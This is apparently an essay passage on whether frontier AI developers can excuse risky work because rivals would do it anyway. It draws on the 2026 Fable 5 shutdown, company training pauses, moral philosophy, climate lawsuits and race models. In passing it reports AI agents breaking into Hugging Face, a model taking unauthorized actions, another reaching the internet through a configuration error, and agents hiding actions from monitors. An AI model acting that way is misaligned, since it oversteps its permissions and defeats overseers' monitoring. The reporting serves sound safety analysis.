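In June 2026 the US government unintentionally created something like an experiment. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even its own foreign employees, and the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Its other models stayed available. The government then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

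The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a replacement argument, writing that the technique had turned up only minor software flaws and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. The newsletter *AI #173* agrees that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 easily found the same flaws. If so, s was close to 1 for that task, and the shutdown prevented hardly any of the harm that had prompted it. This reasoning doesn't extend to everything Fable 5 could do, though, because a model that is substantially better than all the others must be able to do some things they can't. Users had no replacement for those.

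After the shutdown, many users had another Claude model as a replacement within minutes. Anthropic told programmers that new sessions in Claude products would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report that reproduces the notice. Because the shutdown removed one model and left the developer in business, it is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic closed.

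*Quantitative Analysis* nevertheless tried to find out where people went. The table gives its figures for OpenRouter, which measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The last row is Anthropic's share multiplied by the total.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
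| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All traffic, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's traffic, trillions of tokens | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The study concludes that Zhipu took most of what Anthropic lost. That is possible, but the study's daily figures give some reason to doubt it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on a Friday evening. Traffic to Zhipu's older model, GLM-5.1, did not rise over the weekend, and on the Monday it was still below its average for early June. It jumped on the Tuesday, when Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and most of it moved to the new model within days. People who urgently needed a replacement would presumably have started looking before Tuesday.

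A cheap and capable new model can win users even if no other developer stops. The same study cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of R1's release.

The last row of the table also fits poorly with the idea that customers fled. In the final week of June, Anthropic's traffic was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. OpenRouter isn't typical of the market either. OpenAI had less than 5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet its annualized revenue was above $40 billion by August, according to Hammond.

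Company accounts give a rough check on how much difference a stoppage makes. Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's gains that summer came from GPT-5.6, a cheaper model released in July, after Fable 5 was back. By August, price and performance mattered more to customers than the fear of another shutdown.

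Rivals responded faster than customers did. Within a day of the order, according to aicentral, Zhipu had announced GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had released a new programming model. Zhipu's shares closed up 33% the following Monday. Models of that size take longer than a day to train, so the shutdown could have affected the timing and advertising of the releases, but not whether the models existed. OpenAI was less able to take advantage, because the government had also asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, and it complied. If a company chose to stop, the government would not normally be holding back its closest replacement too.

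Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) suggested that it might give open-weight models, including Chinese ones, a big boost. Any shift to those models probably raised r, because Anthropic could monitor how someone who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 used the service, but not how someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 used that model. The shift was only partial, however. Mint reports that by autumn companies were using a variety of models and sending some of their tasks to cheap Chinese ones. Fortune's July report adds that Western businesses still worried about the reputational risk of using a Chinese model and about a possible US ban.

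### OpenAI's pauses

The shutdown of Fable 5 stopped a company from selling a model but not from training new ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, OpenAI instead paused some of its training and kept selling its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 18 August, though smaller training runs continued. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI still planned to release Astra.

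This is a unilateral pause only in a narrow sense. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for two weeks while everyone else kept going, a competitor six months behind would have closed about a thirteenth of the gap, which is too little for any outside test of the models to detect reliably.

At the start of September, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, disclosed that it had also paused some training. Its earlier public position had seemed to support the replacement argument. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, and Axios presented the story as a standoff in which OpenAI had backed down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two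 incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that most of the work had since resumed under new safeguards.

So for part of the summer, the rival that was supposed to be continuing may have stopped too. Anthropic stopped because of its own incidents and gave no sign of responding to OpenAI, so this wasn't a conditional pause. But it shows how easily outsiders can get s wrong. Anyone who had estimated it in mid-August from the two companies' statements would have assumed that one was continuing while the other waited.

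Another apparent reaction to OpenAI's slowdown was probably a coincidence. Meta released a family of open-weight models on 10 August (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), the same day that news of the slowdown came out. Nothing suggests that Meta had known about the slowdown or changed its plans, and the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so they weren't replacements for Astra.

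OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This pause was broader but shorter than the one in August.

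The September pause, which lasted less than two weeks, is the best evidence so far of what a delay can achieve. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted research systems, and they found ways to escape, move between machines and reach the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software relies on. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released a corrected version, so the pause also helped to protect many people who had never used an OpenAI product.

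OpenAI could perhaps have run the same tests without stopping anything else, but its most capable models would have kept training inside those systems while the company was still finding and closing ways for them to get out. OpenAI also didn't find every problem during the pause. The same report describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which had found that agents could hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

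It is harder to establish how much these measures set OpenAI back. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company wouldn't pass this cost on to customers, and that Sam Altman expected new models to ship soon and the pause to affect later releases. OpenAI seems to have been gaining on Anthropic commercially in the same months. But the OpenAI models that customers were choosing between in August had finished training before the pause, so any commercial harm would show up later, when it would be difficult to separate from the effects of everything else that had happened.

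### If a developer stopped for good

Everyone expected these interruptions to end. When a competitor is idle for 11 days, rivals don't build data centres, engineers don't change jobs, and investors don't move their money. They would do these things if a frontier developer closed permanently. Anthropic has committed to buying $100 billion of computing from Amazon, according to aicentral, and if Anthropic disappeared, Amazon would try to sell that capacity to somebody else. Anthropic's researchers would get job offers within the week. These responses would raise s over a year or two, well beyond what the events of 2026 could reveal.

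Governments might respond too. Thorbecke reports that after the Fable 5 order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country would have done something wrong if it didn't "build out and diversify". If other countries build their own models because they no longer trust American suppliers, the loss of one developer could eventually lead to several new ones. But Carney was reacting to a foreign government that had cut off access overnight. A company that gave customers a year's notice and explained that it thought its next model was too dangerous to build would send a rather different message.

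That message could also lower s. Some of the company's engineers would presumably decline to do the same work for a competitor after hearing their employer call it unsafe, and engineers elsewhere might quit. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused in August, which suggests that staff act on such judgements. And if rivals have been learning from the developer's models and published ideas, they would lose that source too.

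Without a case of this kind to study, estimates of s for frontier training are mostly guesses, and the replacement argument is sensitive to them. If a developer is right that its replacements would do 20% more harm than it does, its presence reduces harm only if s is above 0.83. The threshold is higher if its presence also speeds up the field. For routine office work over several years, an s of 0.9 is quite plausible. For the most capable model in the world over the next six months, the evidence from 2026 is compatible with both 0.9 and 0.3.

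## Whether being replaceable excuses a harmful act

Even if a developer could prove that another company would otherwise do the same work at the same time with the same results, the developer would still need the replacement argument's last premise, that an act is not wrong if it makes no outcome worse. Philosophers were debating that premise long before companies sold language models, often using examples about weapons.

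### George and the keener rival

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife works to support the family, which puts some strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the research will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

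This is the ambitious form of the replacement argument, in which the world is worse if George turns down the job. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, seems bound to tell him to take it. Part of Williams's complaint is that a utilitarian would find this answer obvious.

If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether George or his rival brings about a bad outcome. George is then as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may have built much of his life around convictions like his opposition to these weapons. If he has to drop them whenever other people's plans change which action has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his convictions. Williams calls this an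 attack on George's integrity.

A utilitarian could reply that George's misery in the job also counts. Williams rejects this reply because, if taking the job is right, George's guilt rests on a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian should give it very little or no weight. A harsher reply is that George is being squeamish and other people will suffer for it. This has some force, but to accept it George would have to treat his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when to him it is a judgement that the work is wrong. Philosophers still disagree about how much the integrity objection weakens utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against it and two other objections from the same essay.

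Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, but he does not claim that clean hands always matter more than results. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right, though not obviously right, that Jim should do it. On his view, then, someone else's readiness to do worse can sometimes justify doing a terrible thing oneself.

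Williams doesn't say exactly what separates the two cases. One possibility he raises is that Jim's prisoners are real people standing in front of him, while other potential victims are hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. A developer that builds dangerous models to prevent a later catastrophe is closer to George in this respect.

In other respects, a frontier developer has a weaker excuse than George. George has been told who would replace him, while the developer can only forecast that someone would. His choice is also private enough for Williams to set aside the chance that others will follow his example, whereas competitors watch frontier developers closely. Williams warns that examples like these start in the middle and cut off questions about how the person got there. George didn't found the laboratory, but some frontier developers helped start the race that they now say would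 go on without them.

However, the integrity objection can justify refusing, but it gives a critic much less reason to condemn someone who accepts without a qualm. George's rival would not violate his own convictions by taking the job, and neither would founders who sincerely believe that careful people should build AI. To show that they act wrongly, a critic needs an argument about the act itself.

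### The bandits' beans

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover came close to accepting the replacement argument's last premise. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for a Pomona College ethics course, Glover holds that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But much of his paper shows how easily people persuade themselves that an act makes no difference when it does.

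They may be suffering from what he calls a size illusion. People who see that a donation won't end a famine can easily conclude that it won't matter to anyone, though it may save a life. A company that says closing its app wouldn't end AI fraud is probably right, but closing it might still save some people from losing their savings.

Glover's most famous example involves a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If every bandit took one villager's lunch, each would plainly have harmed somebody. Instead, every bandit takes a single bean from each bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, and yet all the lunches are gone. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, which gives each bandit a share of the total:

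10,000 beans / 100 bandits = 100 beans, or one lunch

Each has done as much harm as if he had taken a bowl. Glover applies the principle to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. It doesn't apply to an election, where a sharp line separates winning from losing and votes beyond the winning one don't change the result.

Some of the harm that AI models do builds up from many small contributions. Nobody could measure how much one fake video weakens people's trust in recordings, but if a company's model makes a hundredth of the fakes, the company is responsible for roughly a hundredth of the damage.

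But suppose a 101st bandit is waiting behind a tree and will take the place of anyone who drops out. A bandit who stays at home now saves no beans, and if nothing else changes, Glover's view implies that he may as well go. Glover rejects the excuse that "our share is tiny" but accepts the excuse that "someone else would do it", provided that it is true.

Being replaceable often won't excuse a harmful act, partly because of what Glover calls spirals, in which one person's act influences what others do later. A party that is bound to lose an election still has reason to want every vote, since a worse defeat makes it look hopeless and drives away more voters next time. The same reasoning applies to an arms dealer who says that a regime will get its weapons from somebody. If other dealers are starting to refuse, one more refusal may persuade the next, while a sale that seems to change nothing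 helps to break the boycott.

A common reply to the dealer is "What if everyone did that?" Glover isn't much impressed by it, because it isn't clear what "that" refers to. The dealer could say that he is selling weapons to killers, or that he is selling weapons the buyer would otherwise get elsewhere, and everyone doing the second sounds less alarming.

Glover also worries that if people believed him, they would excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it made no difference. He therefore considers keeping the principle to a small circle of people who understand it. Experiments are needed to find out how readily people misuse the excuse, but it is awkward for a company to publicly use a principle that is safe only while few people have heard of it.

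### Two shots, either of them fatal

If two people shoot the same man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, philosophers call his death overdetermined. He would have died even if one of them had held fire, so the replacement argument's last premise implies that neither did anything wrong, although he would be alive if neither had fired. Most people will take this as a sign that the premise is flawed.

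In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replies that it is a mistake to consider only each act's own effects. An act that harms nobody on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The two shooters form such a group. A passer-by doesn't belong to it, because the man would have lived if the shooters alone had held fire.

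Consequentialists have another reply that doesn't need groups. Before firing, the first shooter can't be certain that the second will fire and hit. If there is a 90% chance that the second will kill the man, the first shot raises his chance of dying from 90% to 100%:

1 − 0.9 = 0.1

Adding ten percentage points to someone's risk of death is very wrong on any moral view. Most real cases are like this, because hardly anyone can be sure of being replaced. The only exception is when a second shooter's bullet is already in the air and certain to kill. A consequentialist then has to say that the first shot's effects didn't make it wrong, though punishing the shooter may deter others. That sounds callous, but it isn't absurd, because nothing the first shooter could have done at that point would have helped the victim.

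Parfit's principle fits George's situation less well than the shooters'. George's rival hasn't done anything yet, and never will if George takes the job. But the smallest group that could have prevented the research would have to include the rival, whose only contribution was being willing to do it. It would be strange to say that they made the weapons together when only George made them. Likewise, if a gunman kills someone whom a second gunman was waiting to shoot, the first is the killer.

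Frontier developers can be in either position. If several of them already sell models with the same dangerous ability, and criminals could use any of those models for the same attack, the developers resemble the two shooters and Parfit's principle applies. If a developer instead points to a company that would enter the market once the developer left, it is more like the gunman with somebody waiting behind him. Parfit's principle gives a critic little help in that case, so the critic has to rely on Williams's idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. A thorough consequentialist rejects that idea.

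### Taking part in what others do

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a different account of group wrongdoing in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew could have saved the city by staying behind. Kutz holds each airman accountable because the airman intentionally did his part in a joint project, however little difference that part made.

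This reasoning works well inside a company. An engineer who built Grok's image tool can't escape blame by saying that a colleague would have written the same code. It works much less well between companies, because competitors share no project and each would be pleased to see the other fail. Sellers are also a hard case, because an arms dealer may know exactly what a customer intends without caring whether the customer succeeds.

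Forge argues in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to do harm unless the harm is justified. This principle applies to sellers even if they don't share the buyer's aims. Forge is writing about weapons designers and doesn't ask whether somebody else would have supplied the means, but one of his examples bears on the question. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that German scientists would build one for the Nazis. As Forge tells it, by the time the Americans had worked out how to make most of their bombs, it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. Szilard and other scientists urged the US government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island, but it ignored them and bombed two Japanese cities.

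Szilard's reason for building the bomb was that a rival might build one first. There turned out to be no such rival, but the bomb still existed and Szilard had no say over it. Anyone who builds something dangerous because of what a competitor might do should therefore keep checking on the competitor, and ask whether they could still stop if that reason no longer held.

A consequentialist will count many of the effects of complicity, such as the skill a participant adds or the example they set for others. Where there are no such effects, the consequentialist will say that an intention to take part is evidence of the person's character but does not settle whether the act was wrong. The disagreement over George is the same, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

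### In defence of the arms dealer

*The Sniper and the Psychopath*, by the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, defends the dealer by arguing that the world sometimes needs people without scruples to do the work, and that the rest of us benefit when they do it. This defense doesn't depend on the claim that another dealer would make the sale.

The title refers to a parable in which a sniper has wounded a soldier and shoots each comrade who runs out to rescue him. The platoon has a safe way out, but nobody will abandon the wounded man, whether out of friendship, duty or a promise. Then a soldier who cares only about himself shoots the wounded man. The others are outraged and secretly relieved, and the whole platoon retreats. More of them survive than if they had all been decent, and none of the decent ones had to do the killing. MacIntosh thinks the weapons industry has a similar role. Societies sometimes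 need weapons, and the profit motive attracts people willing to make them, which leaves everybody else free to be humane.

MacIntosh even defends selling weapons to whoever can pay. In one example, two small nations are fighting an endless war, and no one can tell which is in the right. One of them comes into a little money, buys better weapons and wins, which ends the killing. A dealer who would sell only to the deserving side could not have ended the war. MacIntosh also argues that decent societies tend to grow rich, because rights, the rule of law and freedom from corruption attract people, so selling the best weapons to those who can afford them tends to arm the better side. On this view, moral judgement may be a worse guide, since religion, tribal loyalty and self-interest distort it.

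An obvious objection is that a vicious regime might get rich by striking oil. MacIntosh replies that people usually dispute who is in the right, that luck in resources can help make a country better, and that bad regimes eventually lose to richer and more attractive ones, as Nazi Germany did. MacIntosh admits in a footnote that "eventually" is difficult to define, which is a large concession given what the Nazis did before they lost. MacIntosh also considers a fallback position in which dealers would sell only to virtuous buyers, except in deadlocks where neither side has a better claim.

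If this defence works for arms, a frontier developer might adapt it. It could argue that somebody has to build models that can find flaws in software, for instance, so that defenders can repair them, and that a company willing to do this dangerous work spares everyone else from doing it. This is a serious argument, and better than just pointing to competitors. But it is hard to combine with the replacement argument, because if plenty of other companies would do the work, the world doesn't need this one to do it.

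The parable also does not excuse the man who fires the shot. MacIntosh leaves open whether he did wrong, but says we should prosecute him because otherwise we would be complicit. So we can be glad that someone did a useful thing and still put him on trial for it. A developer that adopted this defence would likewise have to accept being sued for what it did.

Ability to pay is a poor guide in the AI market, whatever its merits among nations over several decades. One of the criminals Anthropic found using Claude ran a shop for stolen payment cards and could presumably afford a subscription. When Grok undressed women in photographs, there was also no deadlock between equally good sides. The women were clearly being wronged, and under Forge's principle, supplying the means was wrong. MacIntosh's argument is strongest for tools whose harmful uses might be justified, and it does not excuse supplying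 other tools.

MacIntosh also uses George, but changes the story. In this version, George is a bad chemist who would set the project back by years, so he can join the laboratory with a clear conscience, whereas Williams's George would only be less zealous than his rival. MacIntosh's George takes the job to make the work fail, so his case does not fit frontier developers, which raise money from investors to make the work succeed.

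### Coal that others would mine and oil that others would sell

Courts have faced the same excuse in climate cases, where companies say that if they didn't supply a fuel, a competitor would. Lawyers call this argument market substitution.

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* [2019] NSWLEC 7, the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused consent for the Rocky Hill coal mine. Walker (2019) explains that the court was deciding on the merits whether the mine should go ahead. In many other leading climate cases, judges have only reviewed whether someone else's decision was lawful. The case concerned the mine's visual impact and its effect on nearby land as well as the climate.

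Chief Judge Brian Preston rejected the substitution argument on two grounds, in a passage that Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reproduces. First, he cited a 2017 ruling in which a US appeals court called the assumption of perfect substitution irrational because it contradicts supply and demand. If a mine doesn't open, coal becomes a little scarcer and more expensive, and somebody burns less of it. This ground concerns the substitution rate. Second, he found a "logical flaw" in the argument, since an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative might cause the same one. This directly denies the replacement argument's last premise, at least where nobody can be sure of the replacement.

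The company also argued that the world needs this kind of coal to make steel. According to Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions*, Preston answered that other Australian mines, existing and approved, could meet the demand. So he relied on other suppliers to show that the mine wasn't needed, which fits awkwardly with his refusal to let the company rely on them to show that the mine would do no extra harm. The law firm adds that his position on both points conflicts with cases in Queensland, so the law isn't settled even in Australia.

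Preston's reasoning still exposes a weakness in the company's case. If other mines would supply the same coal, the same steel would be made anyway, so the mine adds no benefit, just as it adds no harm. A frontier developer has the same problem when it claims credit for cures its models may help to find but says the models' harms would have happened anyway. If the developer is fully replaceable, somebody else would have provided the cures too.

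The Dutch case *Milieudefensie v Shell* reached the opposite conclusion on substitution. In 2021 a lower court ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains that the court found Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, under human rights and an unwritten standard of care, but refused to impose the 45% figure.

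The court gave two reasons for refusing to order Shell to cut its customers' emissions. First, there was no scientific consensus on how much an oil and gas company in particular has to cut. Second, Shell resells a lot of fuel that it buys from other companies, and it could obey the order by giving up that trade. Other companies could then take over the trade and cancel out the effect, according to the summary of the ruling in Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024). The environmental group Milieudefensie hoped that an order would also send a signal to other companies, but Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the court thought this too speculative and found that the campaigners had too little legal interest in the claim.

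The argument that someone else would do it anyway is much stronger for reselling fuel than for opening a new mine. If Shell doesn't buy oil that has already been extracted, another trader can buy it the same afternoon, but closing a well or leaving coal in the ground removes some supply, at least for a while. In AI, a business that puts its own name on somebody else's model is like the trader, and probably almost perfectly replaceable. A frontier developer that trains a more capable model than any yet available is harder to replace, more like a company opening a new mine.

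The two courts also treated uncertainty differently because they were deciding different kinds of request. In Gloucester, a company wanted permission for a mine, so doubt about whether another mine would replace it counted against the company. In The Hague, campaigners wanted an order, so doubt about whether the order would work counted against the campaigners. The same developer could therefore lose the argument before a licensing authority and win it before a judge, and both decisions could be correct.

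Later rulings have mostly gone against the excuse, but the Shell case isn't over. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. States can't justify weak measures by pointing to the inaction of others, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Dutch Court Draws On ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026). That case concerned a government's duties to its own inhabitants, which are wider than a seller's duties.

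A closer comparison is a Paris court's ruling of 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, reported in Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026). According to a Milieudefensie statement that Duurzaam Ondernemen published as *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*, the judges also rejected TotalEnergies' argument that an obligation would be ineffective. Milieudefensie is Shell's opponent and the judgment helps it, so this is one side's account.

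The Dutch Supreme Court heard the Shell case on 22 May 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell still calls a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. Milieudefensie accuses Shell of contradicting itself by warning that a cut would endanger energy supplies while saying that other companies would sell the same oil and gas. The complaint seems fair unless Shell means that replacements would arrive too late to prevent a shortage. In that case, they would also arrive too late to cancel out the whole benefit of the cut. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. In April 2026 Milieudefensie also filed a second case, asking the court to stop Shell drilling new oil and gas fields. The argument about resold fuel wouldn't defeat that demand.

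### Blame, liability and what an order can change

In the Shell appeal, the court found that the company had a duty but declined to order what the claimants wanted. Blame, legal liability and the usefulness of a court order are separate matters, and a company's replaceability affects each one differently.

Whether being replaceable reduces blame depends on one's moral theory. Glover would excuse an act that makes no difference, while Williams would deny that a rival's willingness to take the job settles what George should do. Even someone who agrees with Glover can blame a company that never checked whether it was replaceable. A developer that assumes it is replaceable because the assumption is profitable has been reckless, even if the assumption turns out to be correct.

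Liability for an injury usually depends much more on what the defendant did than on whether someone else was ready to do it. A murder defendant can't escape conviction by proving that another person was about to kill the victim. When two fires have merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have held the person who started one of them liable, because otherwise each person could blame the other and the owner would get nothing. If a court finds that ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, OpenAI could hardly defend itself by saying that he might have used another chatbot.

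Compensation also helps the people a company injured, whether or not another company replaces it. An order about future conduct is meant to prevent further harm, so replacement can make it less effective. If a court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in pictures, some users would go to an undressing website, but the order would still protect women from users who didn't bother to switch, and from having the pictures appear on X.

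The US states' conditional demand that OpenAI stop developing self-improving models is far more vulnerable to the reasoning in the Shell appeal. OpenAI could argue that its competitors would continue and the danger would remain. The states would then have to show that a delay at one company is worthwhile, or sue the other developers too.

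## What happens when every developer reasons this way

If the states sued every frontier developer at once, each could tell the court that the others would keep building models if it stopped, and each might be right. But the others are building partly for the same reason, so the prediction that someone else will build the models can come true because enough companies believe it.

### Two developers and four outcomes

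Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between restraint, such as holding back a model until they can control it, and racing. The invented numbers in the table rate how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so A does better by following the replacement argument. But A would also do better by racing if B held back, getting 4 instead of 3. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A would still do better by racing even if inspectors in B's data centres proved that B had stopped.

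Now lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, perhaps because a company that rushes ahead could lose control of what it builds, or because a government would fine it. A should still race if B does. But if B restrains, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

restrain: 3p

race: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is better for A when 3p is more than 1 + p, where p is the probability that B holds back. That is true whenever p is above one half, so A only has to believe that B is more likely than not to hold back, and inspectors could give it that confidence. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies may still race if each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that neither did.

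A company with a high opinion of itself needs more assurance. Suppose A considers B so careless that letting B race alone would be worth −2 to A instead of 0. Restraint then pays only when:

3p − 2(1 − p) > 1 + p, or p > 3/4

If two companies each think "better us than them", both need much more convincing before they will stop. The belief therefore makes a race harder to stop even when stopping would suit them both.

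Anthropic talks, at least in public, as if it were in an assurance game. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a recent essay in which the company said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors did too and it could verify this. But a company that secretly valued racing alone at 4 would have every reason to write the same thing.

### Racing to the Precipice

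*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem more fully. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

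Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. Losing to a team whose AI turns out safe is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. Their main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

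The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities shows why. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore leave the leader alone as long as:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, it chooses 0.5, and if enmity is 0.2, it chooses complete safety. Extra teams raise the risk because they reduce the average lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When enmity is 1, going from two teams to five therefore raises the average chance of disaster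 from 67% to 83%.

The finding about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead. Inspectors would instead report whether a developer had stopped, and the teams in the model have no way to agree to stop. The finding therefore doesn't show that inspectors can't help end a race.

The model's biggest assumption is that finishing first decides everything. So far it hasn't, since several companies sell AI models of similar ability and the one in second place still earns billions. If second place is worth having, developers have less reason to take risks with safety. In the model, safety work only causes delay, though some customers will pay for it. The percentages are therefore not a forecast, but the basic mechanism, in which a developer with a close rival has more to lose by being cautious, doesn't depend on them.

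### Mice, money and groups of eight

Neither model shows whether real people behave worse when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019) with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. They had seen a video of mice dying this way.

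The other 128 people were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time, and anyone who voted to kill got €10. One vote to kill was enough to kill all eight mice. The participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been gassed. The researchers could therefore make a replacement argument too, that the mice would have died anyway.

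Alone, 46.0% of people chose to kill. In groups 58.6% did, and every group's mice died. The deaths are the more striking result but the less informative one. If people in groups had behaved exactly as people did alone, the share of groups in which all eight refused would have been:

0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007

With only 16 groups, all the mice would very probably have died anyway. Most of the damage came from the rule that one vote was enough. AI development may work similarly if one developer that refuses to stop can undo the restraint of all the others.

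The rise of 12.6 percentage points is better evidence that the excuse changes what people do. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large, but a second experiment supports the finding. People could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, a single selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups.

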